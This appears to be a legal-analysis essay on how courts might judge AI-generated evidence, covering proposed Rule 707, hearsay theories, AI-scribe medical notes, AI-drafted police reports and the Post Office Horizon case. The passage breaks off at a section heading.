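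Capra prepared three versions. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the AI was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Committee members preferred a middle version, which ordinarily requires an expert to establish reliability but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A thermostat arguably fits that definition, but the rule would apply only where a person would need to be an expert to give the same evidence.

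In a draft note to accompany the rule, the committee lists what it expects judges to consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
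- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

The officer's chatbot would do badly on almost all of these. The prosecutor would need evidence that the chatbot can pick burglars from short lists of names, and probably no one has tested this. The chatbot might also name someone else if the officer asked again, much as Copilot gave the New York court three different answers to the same calculation.

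Using an expert would still leave a difficulty, because the chatbot's answer depends on what two witnesses told the police. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert violates the defendant's right of confrontation by telling the jury what an absent analyst reported, even if only to explain her own opinion. According to Furman, most lower courts have since held that the expert may not rely on such statements either. If those courts are right, a prosecutor who cannot produce the two witnesses may be unable to use an expert's opinion based on the chatbot's reading of what they said.

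Rule 707 may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee held back the new version so that technical experts and practicing lawyers could examine it in the fall. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston began with a panel on forged recordings. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers those, and it concerns whether a recording is authentic, not whether an AI's conclusion is reliable. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

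### Waiting for more cases

The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that the problem had not yet appeared in court. She added that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

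Another practical reason to wait is that a definition of AI written in 2026 may seem outdated by the time it becomes law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, and suggested that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

The same delay is also a reason to start early, because if rulemakers wait for a run of bad cases, the courts will face several more years of them before any remedy arrives.

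People also disagree about whether the cases already exist. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association made the same point in their comments. Each side has an interest in its view, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it. The scarcity of court decisions does not settle the question, because no judge will rule on the evidence if Hale's lawyer fails to object or if Hale pleads guilty after hearing about the chatbot.

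The redundancy argument depends on judges recognizing that the officer's answer is effectively expert opinion. Some would, but others might reason that Rule 702 applies only to a witness who testifies as an expert, and that the officer never claimed to be one. Under the existing rules, Hale's outcome could depend on which judge he gets and how alert his lawyer is.

### Treating the AI as an absent speaker

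Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The officer could then repeat the chatbot's conclusion only if an exception or exemption applied, just as if a colleague had told her that Hale did it. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Bellin thinks most of American evidence law, including the rules on experts and forgeries, can handle AI. The problem arises when ordinary witnesses repeat what an AI "told" them, and the hearsay rule already covers witnesses who repeat what other people told them.

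The great advantage of Bellin's proposal is that it excludes the AI's statement by default. It would be strange for a chatbot's opinion of who committed a burglary to reach the jury more easily than a detective's. Hale's lawyer would need only a one-word objection, and the prosecutor would have to find a reason to let the statement in.

The federal committee does not think hearsay law fits because, as Furman's report explains, "the solution to hearsay is cross-examination", which an AI process cannot undergo. As it stands, this objection is unconvincing. Nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and Rule 804 sets out when her statements may be admitted anyway. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with the statements of absent declarants, as information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

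The committee borrowed from hearsay law when it redrafted Rule 707. It modeled the notice requirement partly on the one in the residual exception. In its draft note, the committee also suggests that an opponent might attack an AI's conclusion by showing that the system has contradicted itself, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent declarant.

The committee's objection would be stronger if it relied on one purpose of the hearsay rule, which is to make parties bring the speaker to court. Nobody can usefully put a chatbot on the witness stand. Even so, exclusion would do some good in Hale's case, because it would push the prosecutor to call the two witnesses whose descriptions the chatbot used, and they are better sources than the chatbot.

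The exceptions are a more serious difficulty because most assume a human speaker, as noted on Haub Advocacy, the Pace University blog. The officer's chatbot had no interests that its statement could damage and no firsthand knowledge of the burglary. That leaves the residual exception, Rule 807, which has two main conditions. The circumstances and any corroborating evidence must give sufficient guarantees that the statement is trustworthy, and the statement must be more probative than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain.

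The condition about other evidence lets a judge exclude the chatbot's answer without asking how language models work. If the prosecutor can call the two witnesses, the jury does not need a chatbot's reading of what they said. Rule 707 has no such condition, so a judge applying it might have to hear about training data and error rates before ruling.

Useful AI output, though, would mostly have to be admitted through the residual exception, Rule 807. If a prosecutor offered a match from a well-tested face-matching program, the judge would want to know its error rate and whether the testers had used similar photographs. The draft note to Rule 707 includes those questions, whereas Rule 807 gives the judge only a general standard. The traditional exceptions draw on what judges know, or think they know, about people, such as how the fear of death affects honesty. Judges have no comparable common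 sense about how a model behaves.

Bellin calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting AI evidence. Its structure, which keeps everything out until the party offering it justifies an exception, does seem well suited, but most of the existing exceptions seem a doubtful fit. Rulemakers could combine the two proposals by defining AI statements as hearsay and writing a new exception for those that meet Rule 707's requirements.

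They would still have to define AI. A careless definition could turn the Google Earth tack into hearsay, although courts handle such evidence without much trouble. The Rule 707 redraft avoids this by exempting facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. A wider definition of hearsay could include a similar exemption. Widening the definition would not by itself give Hale a constitutional right to confront anyone, because that right comes from the Sixth Amendment.

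### Making parties disclose how they used AI

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has focused on disclosure. Under its draft, when a party acknowledges that evidence came from AI, a judge could require that party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), the priorities include unrepresentative data and discrimination prohibited by Ontario's Human Rights Code. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, said it had sent a heavily amended draft to the province's attorney general and that he expected revised text in November 2026.

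The amended version appears to give judges more discretion. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* describes an earlier proposal that would have required parties to name the software, list the categories of its training data, and show that its output was valid and reliable in every case.

The committee had difficulty deciding whether lawyers should have to disclose their prompts. Lauwers points out that an AI asked to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues will answer differently from one asked to compare the worker's lack of productivity. But a lawyer's prompts may reveal her strategy, and solicitor-client privilege may protect them. The committee therefore left disclosure to the judge, with a warning, in Lauwers's words: "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

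Ontario's rules would apply only to civil cases, but the pharmacy might sue Hale for its losses and offer the chatbot's answer as evidence. The prompt would then be the most useful thing for his lawyer to see, because it would show that the officer gave the chatbot four names and asked it to choose one. She didn't ask whether the evidence pointed to any of them, so even a lawyer who knows nothing about machine learning could see that the answer is very weak evidence that the burglar was on the list at all.

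Other kinds of disclosure are harder to use. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) warned that people with little money, or without a lawyer, would be at a significant disadvantage against a richer party with AI evidence. To challenge that evidence, they might have to find out whether the system's training data were biased, whether it weighed its variables properly and whether anyone had tested the system well. A judge can order the other side to hand over a validation study, but a litigant who cannot afford an expert may not be able to tell whether the study is sound.

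The party offering the evidence has costs too. In *Ontario Bar Association's Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence*, lawyers object that an ordinary witness probably couldn't explain why software gives valid and reliable results. They suggest that courts could keep a list of approved programs, subject to conditions such as correct inputs and prompts, or accept certificates from lawyers. A list would save money for tools that do one job. It would work less well for chatbots, because approving one to sort documents wouldn't show whether it can identify burglars.

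Public documentation could reduce some of the expense. Cole describes a California statute, AB 2013, that requires developers to document their training data publicly, and suggests that lawyers could use the documents to challenge AI evidence. The documents would probably help most with a specialized system. A general chatbot is trained on such a wide range of text that even a full description of it would not show whether the chatbot could solve a burglary.

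### Keeping AI conclusions out of evidence

These proposals try to answer how to make AI outputs usable in court, a question Nakamura (2026) rejects in *AI Must Not Testify*. According to its subtitle, the article instead derives design principles for legal AI from the hearsay rule.

A court could exclude AI conclusions from evidence without stopping anyone from using AI. Police already follow up anonymous tips that no prosecutor would read to a jury as proof. The officer could treat the chatbot's answer as a reason to check where Hale was that night, and the jury would then hear whatever she found. If the suggestion was good, the prosecutor would lose little by leaving out the chatbot's answer.

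Flat bans also have some precedent. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded all polygraph results, noting the lack of consensus that polygraphs were reliable.

But a ban makes most sense for a technology whose results are generally doubtful, and AI's reliability varies enormously from one task to another. A complete ban would exclude both the officer's chatbot and a weather model that reconstructs a storm better than any eyewitness could. It would also bind defendants. If a well-tested program showed that Hale could not have been the burglar on the pharmacy's camera, his lawyer could not present that result to the jury.

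New York legislators have considered a less drastic rule. A bill described in Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence* would admit an AI's new conclusions only if they were "substantially supported" by independent, admissible evidence. This could stop a prosecutor from building a case on a chatbot alone, but it would be hard to decide what counts as independent. The two witnesses' descriptions fit the chatbot's answer, but the chatbot based its answer partly on those descriptions. A jury that treated the answer as further support for the witnesses would be counting the same observations twice.

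### The chatbot and a face-matching program compared

The officer's chatbot is a fairly easy case, and most of these approaches would probably keep its answer out. They give different results in a harder case. Suppose the pharmacy's camera caught the burglar's face and a program matched it to Hale. Independent testers have found the program highly accurate on similar footage, but the technician who ran it cannot explain how it works. The table gives the probable result under each approach and assumes that Ontario's and New York's proposals govern the trial.

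| Approach | The chatbot picks Hale from the notes | The tested program matches Hale's face |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal rules | The judge decides, and it may come in if nobody objects | Probably admitted on modest evidence that the program works |
| Redrafted Rule 707 | Excluded, because nobody can show that the chatbot is reliable at this | Admitted if an expert explains the program, or exceptionally on test results alone |
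| Bellin's wider definition of hearsay | Excluded, because the prosecutor can call the witnesses | Uncertain; probably depends on the residual exception |
| Ontario's draft | Probably excluded once the judge sees the prompt | Probably admitted if the prosecutor discloses the system and its test results |
| New York's bill | Depends on whether the witnesses count as independent support | Admitted if enough other evidence points to Hale |
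| Complete ban | Excluded, though police may use it as a lead | Excluded, though police may use it as a lead |

For the face match, existing law costs the prosecutor little but leaves Hale's lawyer to discover any weakness in the program and explain it to the jury. Rule 707 would normally make the prosecutor pay for an expert, and Hale might then need his own expert to respond. A ban would save both sides the cost of experts but exclude what may be the best evidence of who was in the pharmacy.

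Someone making a decision outside a courtroom can use two of these approaches without waiting for any rule to pass. The condition in the residual exception is the easier one to start with. If the evidence the AI used is available, the decision-maker can examine it and give the AI's conclusion no weight of its own. The questions in the Rule 707 note take more work, but they are worth asking when the AI contributes something that no available witness could, as the face-matching program might.

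## Judging AI records kept as routine business

Decision-makers often encounter AI output as an ordinary entry in somebody's files. Suppose Luis Ruiz falls off a ladder at the warehouse where he works and sees a doctor the next day. Software called an AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a one-page medical note, which the doctor signs between appointments. One line reads, "Examination: full range of movement in lower back." Ruiz later claims compensation for a back injury, and the warehouse's insurer offers the note as evidence that his back was fine.

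The doctor made the note her own statement by signing it, so it is hearsay and the insurer needs an exception. The obvious one is Rule 803(6), for business records, which covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events. Congress passed a forerunner of the rule in 1936 to solve problems like one that arose in a federal prosecution, where a court had refused to admit a bank's books unless the bookkeeper who made each entry could identify it. Nobody could, because the bank had 18 bookkeepers working with machines. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943).

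### The conditions of Rule 803(6)

The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* give several reasons why business records are unusually reliable. Organizations check them systematically, regular work produces habits of precision, businesses rely on them, and employees have a continuing duty to get them right. Checking and reliance can work as well for an AI's records as for a clerk's, but the other two reasons do not carry over. A clerk may grow more careful through repetition, whereas a language model does not improve by writing notes unless someone retrains it, and it cannot lose its job for making mistakes.

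The rule requires somebody to make the record at or near the time of the event, which reduces the danger of faulty memory. An AI scribe that drafts a note within minutes meets this condition, provided that the doctor reads the draft while she remembers the visit. If she signs the whole week's notes on Friday, her memory of Monday's patients has already begun to fade. If an AI summarizes the stored recording a year later, the summary is a new record, even though the recording dates from the visit.

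The information must also come from "someone with knowledge", according to the current text printed by the U.S. Congress. This condition addresses misperception. A model is not "someone", so the knowledge has to be the doctor's. She has it if she tested Ruiz's back and then either described her findings aloud or checked the line before signing. The scribe software received only audio. If Ruiz bent over and nobody spoke, the software would have based any line about his movement on what such notes usually contain. The most useful proof for an AI-written record is a link from each important sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it.

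The organization must also keep the record in the course of a regular activity and regularly make records of that kind. These two conditions mainly reduce insincerity, because a person who writes up every case the same way has less opportunity to slant one. For an AI-written record, regular practice should mean that the clinic uses the same system with the same instructions for every patient, which a log of versions and prompts would show. If the clinic ran Ruiz's recording through a different program after the insurer called, the result would not qualify.

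However, regular record-keeping is weaker evidence of reliability than it used to be. A business that paid clerks to keep a ledger probably had a use for it, but AI can write a page about every telephone call for almost nothing, whether or not anyone will read it.

A custodian of the records or another qualified witness must show that the record meets all these conditions, either by testifying or by signing a certificate under Rule 902(11). The party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. Requiring a witness identifies a person who can answer for the system, though it does not directly reduce any of the four dangers. With an AI scribe, that person should know which model produced the note, what instructions it had, who reviews the drafts and how often they correct them. An office manager who knows only that the software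 files notes promptly could honestly certify that the clinic follows its routine without knowing whether the notes are accurate.

Finally, the judge can exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation indicates that it is untrustworthy. This can address any of the dangers. Ruiz might show that the doctor approved the draft four seconds after opening it, or that the vendor had found a fault in that version of the model. But the clinic and the vendor hold most of this evidence, and the rule puts the burden on him. Someone deciding his claim outside court could reverse the burden and ask the clinic how it checks its notes.

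### Records made with a lawsuit in view

*Palmer* began with a collision at a Massachusetts railroad crossing on Christmas night in 1940. It killed a woman, and her husband sued. The jury had to decide whether the crew had rung the bell, blown the whistle and kept a light burning at the front of the train. Two days after the collision, the engineer had given a signed statement to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a business record.

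The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the accident statement was not a routine business record. The company's business was running trains, and such statements were useful "in litigating, not in railroading". The Court warned that any company could otherwise set up a regular system for recording its own version of accidents and offer the results in court.

AI makes it easy to produce self-serving records routinely. A delivery company could have a model write up every collision within the hour from the driver's account and the van's sensor data, under a standing instruction to protect the company's legal position. The reports would be prompt and uniform, but slanted in the company's favor. The judges in *Palmer* had to infer the engineer's motives from his situation, whereas the motive behind an AI-written report may appear in the model's instructions, so an opponent should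 request those first.

A motive to misrepresent cannot be enough to exclude a record, because most records serve the interests of whoever keeps them. When a majority of the appeals court in *Palmer* described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent", Judge Clark objected in dissent that the same reasoning would exclude almost any grocer's account book. The drafters of Rule 803(6) compromised by presuming that routine records are admissible and letting judges exclude the suspicious ones. According to their notes in the U.S. Code, courts had excluded a doctor's report on an injured litigant when the side that commissioned it offered it as evidence, but had admitted such a report when the other side did. By the same reasoning, a report from the delivery company that attributes a crash to the van's speed deserves more trust than one that attributes it to the cyclist.

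### Outsiders' words inside a record

The other classic limit comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930). A motorcyclist had died in a collision with a truck, and the truck's owners offered a policeman's report as evidence. The policeman had arrived after the crash and written down what people at the scene told him. Nobody knew whether these people had seen the collision or were repeating what others had said. The court held that the business-records exception covers only information from people who have a duty to report it. Although the policeman had such a duty, the bystanders did not, so the report was inadmissible.

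New York courts still apply this limit. A recent entry in the New York Appellate Digest describes a ruling that a police accident report qualifies as a business record if it is based on the officer's own observations, or if the person who supplied the information had a business duty to report it. The neighbor who saw the blue van had no such duty, so under Rule 805 her statement would need its own hearsay exception.

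Medical notes contain many statements from patients, who do not work for the clinic. Another exception, Rule 803(4), covers what patients say to obtain treatment, on the theory that they have a strong motive to be truthful. According to the drafters' notes, it would cover a patient's statement that a car hit him but ordinarily not his statement that the car went through a red light. Ruiz's remark that he fell off a ladder would qualify, but his remark that the ladder was broken probably would not. A scribe can easily merge the two into "Patient fell from defective ladder", and a reader could then think the clinic had established that the ladder was defective. An AI-written record should therefore state who made each claim.

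### Trusting a process without testing it

*Beyond the Witness* (Cheng and Nunn, 2019) argues that the law misunderstands what makes routine records reliable. If a craftsman made a defective chair, a court could learn something by questioning him. If a factory made it, the court needs to examine the production line rather than any one worker. The paper likens a store receipt to the factory's chair. People trust the receipt because of the sales system, and the clerk who scanned the items will not remember them anyway.

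In Cheng and Nunn's view, the business-records exception gives records a "free pass". They imagine a woman who claims that the defendant's actions forced her to use extra electricity for three weeks, and who offers this year's bill and last year's as evidence. A certificate from the electric company makes the bills admissible, but it does not show that the company measures electricity accurately or that it used the same methods in both years. Software updates create the same problem for AI records. If a clinic's vendor replaces its model in March, a change in patients' recorded symptoms in April may come from the new model rather than from the patients.

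Their remedy is "enhanced discovery", which would require the party offering a record to give its opponent access to the process behind it, including policies and performance reviews, and sometimes a chance to test it. For example, a tester could send bank clerks dummy transactions without their knowledge and check what they recorded. Jurors would then consider whether anyone had tested the process, how open it was to outside criticism and whether it followed objective standards. Processes accredited by an independent body, and ordinary devices such as phones and cameras, could be exempt.

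Dummy transactions would suit AI scribes particularly well, because an actor can play a patient with a known history as often as needed, and the tester can compare each note with the script. The expense is harder to justify for a single modest claim like Ruiz's, so the approach would work best if someone tested each product once and published the results.

Cheng and Nunn would also stop requiring some witnesses to testify. They criticize *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a chemist's sworn certificate that a substance was cocaine unless the chemist testified. They argue that an analyst who handles many samples will not remember a particular one, and that the defendant would gain more from a chance to test the laboratory.

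Replying in *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth agrees that courts need better ways to examine processes, but she does not think evidence divides into people and processes. The chemist's certificate combined a machine's result with a person's assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated. Even an eyewitness's identification depends partly on how the police arranged the photographs. For any kind of evidence, Roth would ask what jurors need to know to judge it, and she would extend testing and disclosure to human testimony. She also points out that software testing has limits, because some outputs, such as credit scores, have no known right answer to compare them with.

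Roth's description fits a signed medical note better. The note combines a model's draft with a doctor's assurance, and testing the scribe alone would not show whether the doctor read what she signed. Anyone judging such notes needs to know the error rate in the drafts and the share of those errors that remain after the doctor signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that collected some of this data. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and potential harm, and the vendor supplied figures on how much of the text they had edited. The editing figures alone are ambiguous, since a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because she is busy.

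### What audits of AI medical notes have found

*One note in three* (2026) is an audit of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which included recorded visits in Britain and the United States as well as scripted scenarios. The scribes produced 565 notes. Repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 of them passed a filter for importance. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each one, and 618 survived. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that 31.3 percent of notes had at least one verified failure. That share ranged from 28 to 97 percent depending on what counted as a failure.

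The largest group of errors involved allergies and medication, but two other kinds matter more for evidence. In notes of telephone consultations, two of the three products recorded physical examinations, which cannot take place over the phone, by rewriting the patient's account as something the clinician had observed. Two products also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it, although this happened in only one consultation.

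The line about Ruiz's back could easily be the same type of error as the telephone examinations. He may have told the doctor that he could still bend down, and the scribe may have recorded his remark as a finding. The insurer would then be relying on an examination that nobody carried out.

Other studies report much lower error rates. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of about 1 to 3 percent, though definitions vary between studies. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 data points (about 2 percent) wrong in simulated medication histories. In one case, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

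Part of the difference lies in what the researchers counted. If each fact in a note has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that a note with *n* facts contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If errors were independent, a note with 20 facts and an error rate of 2 percent per fact would have about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error. Real errors are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that the same software can have a low error rate per fact and a high error rate per note. Someone relying on a single line needs the error rate for that kind of line.

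The AI audit has its own weaknesses. Its lead author works for an AI company, Composo, and AI models did the final checking. The same team found that AI judges perform near chance at noticing omissions, because missing information leaves no text to check. They think their own omission count is probably too low. Omissions made up 23 percent of the errors in their audit, compared with 54 to 86 percent in three earlier audits by people. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left something out.

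Omissions matter because Rule 803(7), a companion exception, lets a party prove that something did not happen by showing that the organization's records do not mention it. If Ruiz's note does not mention back pain, the insurer may argue that he never complained of any. That inference is reasonable when a careful person writes down every complaint, but when a scribe often leaves things out, the omission proves little without the recording.

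Vendors and hospitals usually answer that a clinician reviews every note. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe only if somebody examined each note before submitting it. Review should easily catch errors like the one at the Dutch-language clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, where the software transcribed the name of a heart drug as "patient reports no fun". A record of a normal examination that never took place is much harder to spot, because it looks just like a genuine one.

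### AI-drafted police reports

Police reports raise the same questions with more at stake. In 2024 Axon, a major supplier of body cameras in the United States, introduced a product called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it. As first designed, Draft One did not keep the model's draft, so nobody could later tell which sentences the officer had written.

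Prosecutors can seldom put such a report before a jury as evidence against the defendant. Rule 803(8), the exception for public records, covers what officials observe under a duty to report, but in criminal cases it excludes what law-enforcement personnel observe. It admits the findings of official investigations only in civil cases or against the government, because the drafters feared an "almost certain collision with confrontation rights" if prosecutors could use those findings against a defendant. In a civil suit over the red light, a party could offer the report to prove what the officer herself saw.

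The report can still influence a criminal case. Prosecutors read it when they decide whether to bring charges, and most defendants plead guilty without a trial. If there is a trial, the officer may reread the report beforehand to refresh her memory. Under Rule 612, a judge can then let the defense inspect it and question her about it. If she can no longer remember the event well enough to testify fully, Rule 803(5) may let the prosecutor have the report read aloud, provided that she "made or adopted" it while her memory was fresh and that it accurately reflects what she knew. An officer who skimmed and signed a fluent draft has arguably adopted it. But the draft may not accurately reflect what she knew, and after several months she may be unable to separate her own memory from the model's wording.

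States have begun to regulate police reports written with AI. A 2025 Utah law requires any report written partly or wholly with generative AI to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that she has checked it for accuracy. California's stricter SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the report to disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign a statement that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, with a record of who used the AI and what footage it drew on.

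Keeping the first draft is the most valuable of these requirements. Suppose a report reads, "The suspect reached toward his waistband." If the officer added the sentence, it is her own observation and the defense can question her about it. If it was in the model's draft and nothing in the audio supports it, the model made it up. A disclosure that AI helped write the report would not show which of these happened.

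### The Post Office's routine records

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much damage routine records can do when nobody examines how they were produced. From 1999 the Post Office moved its branch accounts onto Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000.

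In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

Horizon's records would have met most of the conditions of Rule 803(6). The system recorded transactions as they happened, from information that counter staff entered as part of their jobs, and it did so in every branch every day. Only the trustworthiness condition could have kept the records out, and a subpostmaster would have needed evidence of faults to invoke it.

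English law made computer records similarly hard to challenge. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. In the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all such evidence. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice invited views on changing it.

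### Who relies on the record and who pays for mistakes

In *Johnson v. Lutz*, the New York Court of Appeals quoted Wigmore's argument that courts should accept records on which the commercial world itself relies. This suggests testing an AI-written record by asking whether the organization that keeps it uses it in its own decisions, and whether the organization would notice and suffer the consequences if it were wrong.

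A bank balance does well on this test because the customer complains if it is too low and the bank loses money if it is too high. The Post Office relied on the balances in its Horizon system, and subpostmasters complained about errors for years. But those balances fail the test because the Post Office made the subpostmasters cover the shortfalls, so it had little financial reason to find out whether the complaints were right. A police department also relies on its reports, but the person harmed by a false statement in one is usually the suspect.

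Some entries in a document can deserve more trust than others. If Ruiz's note records the wrong prescription, the pharmacist or Ruiz may well notice, and the clinic could be liable for any harm. The line about the back examination may not have affected his treatment, and perhaps nobody read it closely until the insurer did. The person deciding his claim could reasonably accept the note as proof of what the doctor prescribed, but should ask for the recording, or ask the doctor, before accepting that she examined his back.

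## Judging statements an AI makes as events happen

Business records are supposed to be reliable because they are made routinely. The present sense impression, the exception in Rule 803(1), depends on timing instead. It covers a statement describing or explaining an event, made while the speaker is perceiving it or "immediately after" (U.S. Code, *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay*, 2011). The neighbor who saw the blue van spoke to the investigator a week later, so her account does not qualify. If she had told a friend on the phone at the time, "A van's just gone through on red," the friend could have repeated it in court.

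The theory is that such a speaker has had no time to forget what she saw or invent something else. Early supporters also relied on the listener, who often stood beside the speaker and could check what she described. As *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions* points out, the rule does not require a listener who can do this, so the only listener may be a 911 operator who cannot see or hear the event.

### The objection that lies are quick

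In *United States v. Boyce*, a 2014 Seventh Circuit case, a woman named Portis called 911 and said that Darnell Boyce had hit her and was "going crazy". When the operator asked whether he had a gun, she answered, "I think so." The operator pressed her and warned her about perjury, and she then said she was "positive", according to Justia's *United States v. Boyce* (2014). Police later saw Boyce throw a handgun into a yard. He wrote to Portis from prison asking her to lie for him, she withdrew her story, and neither side called her as a witness. The trial judge admitted the recording both as a present sense impression and as an excited utterance. The ABA Journal's *Posner questions basis for ‘archaic’ hearsay rule, proposes flexible approach* reports that the appeals court upheld its admission as an excited utterance and did not decide whether it was also a present sense impression.

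Posner, in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, agreed with the result but criticized both exceptions. He wrote that most lies are spontaneous, and he quoted a finding that people need less than a second to make one up. His example was someone who immediately and falsely says yes when an acquaintance asks whether his ugly new dog is beautiful. Courts had also stretched "immediately" to cover gaps of 10, 16 and even 23 minutes. Posner wanted a simpler rule that would admit hearsay when it is reliable, jurors can understand its strengths and limitations, and it makes a correct outcome materially more likely. The exception survived his criticism, and Judge Carson (2020) wrote an appeals court's opinion about another 911 call that a trial judge had admitted under it.

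Psychology gives the exception limited support. In *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions*, Lau (2016) found no study that had directly tested the exception's assumptions. Lying generally takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and time pressure makes it harder. But some researchers think that people who stand to gain from a lie tell it by default. People also observe more accurately when they pay attention, which helps a speaker who is describing what she is watching.

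Posner was right that immediacy does not prevent lying, but the facts of *Boyce* suggest another reason to value an early statement. Portis's call was on tape before Boyce wrote his letters, so nothing he wrote could change it. But pressure can also change a statement quickly. During the call, Portis went from thinking that Boyce had a gun to being positive, and a listener who reported only her last answer would have hidden the change.

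### Messages sent before there is a dispute

A year before *Boyce*, Bellin's *eHearsay* proposed a new exception, based largely on this advantage, that would admit many text messages and social media posts by people who had just witnessed something. People write such messages before a lawsuit gives them a reason to distort the facts, and the jury can read their exact words. In one case he discussed, a juror had texted her sister that a man had come to her house and offered her money to vote "not guilty".

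Bellin's exception would cover a recorded communication about something the speaker had recently perceived, unless it was anonymous or made with litigation in mind. The speaker would have to be unavailable or testifying at the trial. Bellin adapted it from an exception that the original drafters of the federal rules approved but Congress rejected.

A memo in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2014) examined each of these conditions. A recording prevents a witness from misquoting the speaker, but it does not make the speaker more truthful. Requiring a communication might be a mistake, because people have more reason to lie to others than to their own diaries. "Recent" is vague, and a Kansas court applying a similar state exception had admitted a statement that a shooting victim made eight days after the event. Miller (2013), in *No Explanation Required?*, accepted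 Bellin's proposal for speakers who testify but not for those who are unavailable. The federal rules still contain no such exception.

### What immediacy does for a model's statement

Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps its vaccines in a cold room. At 2:14 a.m., an AI system that monitors the room's camera sends an alert, "Door open, nobody in room." At 2:16, an AI agent that runs the building's equipment logs, "Called technician, no answer." By morning the vaccines have spoiled. At 9:00, the pharmacy manager asks the agent why it did not call the backup technician, and it replies that it expected the room to stay cold enough until the day shift arrived. The pharmacy's insurer must now decide whether the pharmacy took reasonable care.

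The alert and the log line have an advantage over the explanation because they were written before anyone knew that the vaccines would spoil, so the loss could not affect their wording. By nine, the agent's input included the loss and a question that implied criticism, and both could have affected its explanation. A manager who dislikes the first explanation can also ask again until she gets one she prefers and show the insurer only that, but she cannot redo an alert that went out at 2:14.

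Reporting an event immediately doesn't prevent an AI system from misreading its input. If condensation on the camera lens makes a closed door look open, the alert will be wrong however quickly it is sent. A short delay might even help, because the system could compare several images before sending an alert.

Immediacy also does not stop a model from inventing things. The rule's drafters assumed that lying takes time, and the research Lau reviewed treats lying as extra work. A language model does about the same computation for each token whether the sentence is true or false, so a time limit does not favor the truth. People can also confabulate, or produce a false memory without knowing it is false. Lau found that healthy people do this mostly in memory tests or under long, pressured questioning, but a language model may produce a plausible falsehood in reply to an ordinary request.

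### The alert, the log line and the later explanation

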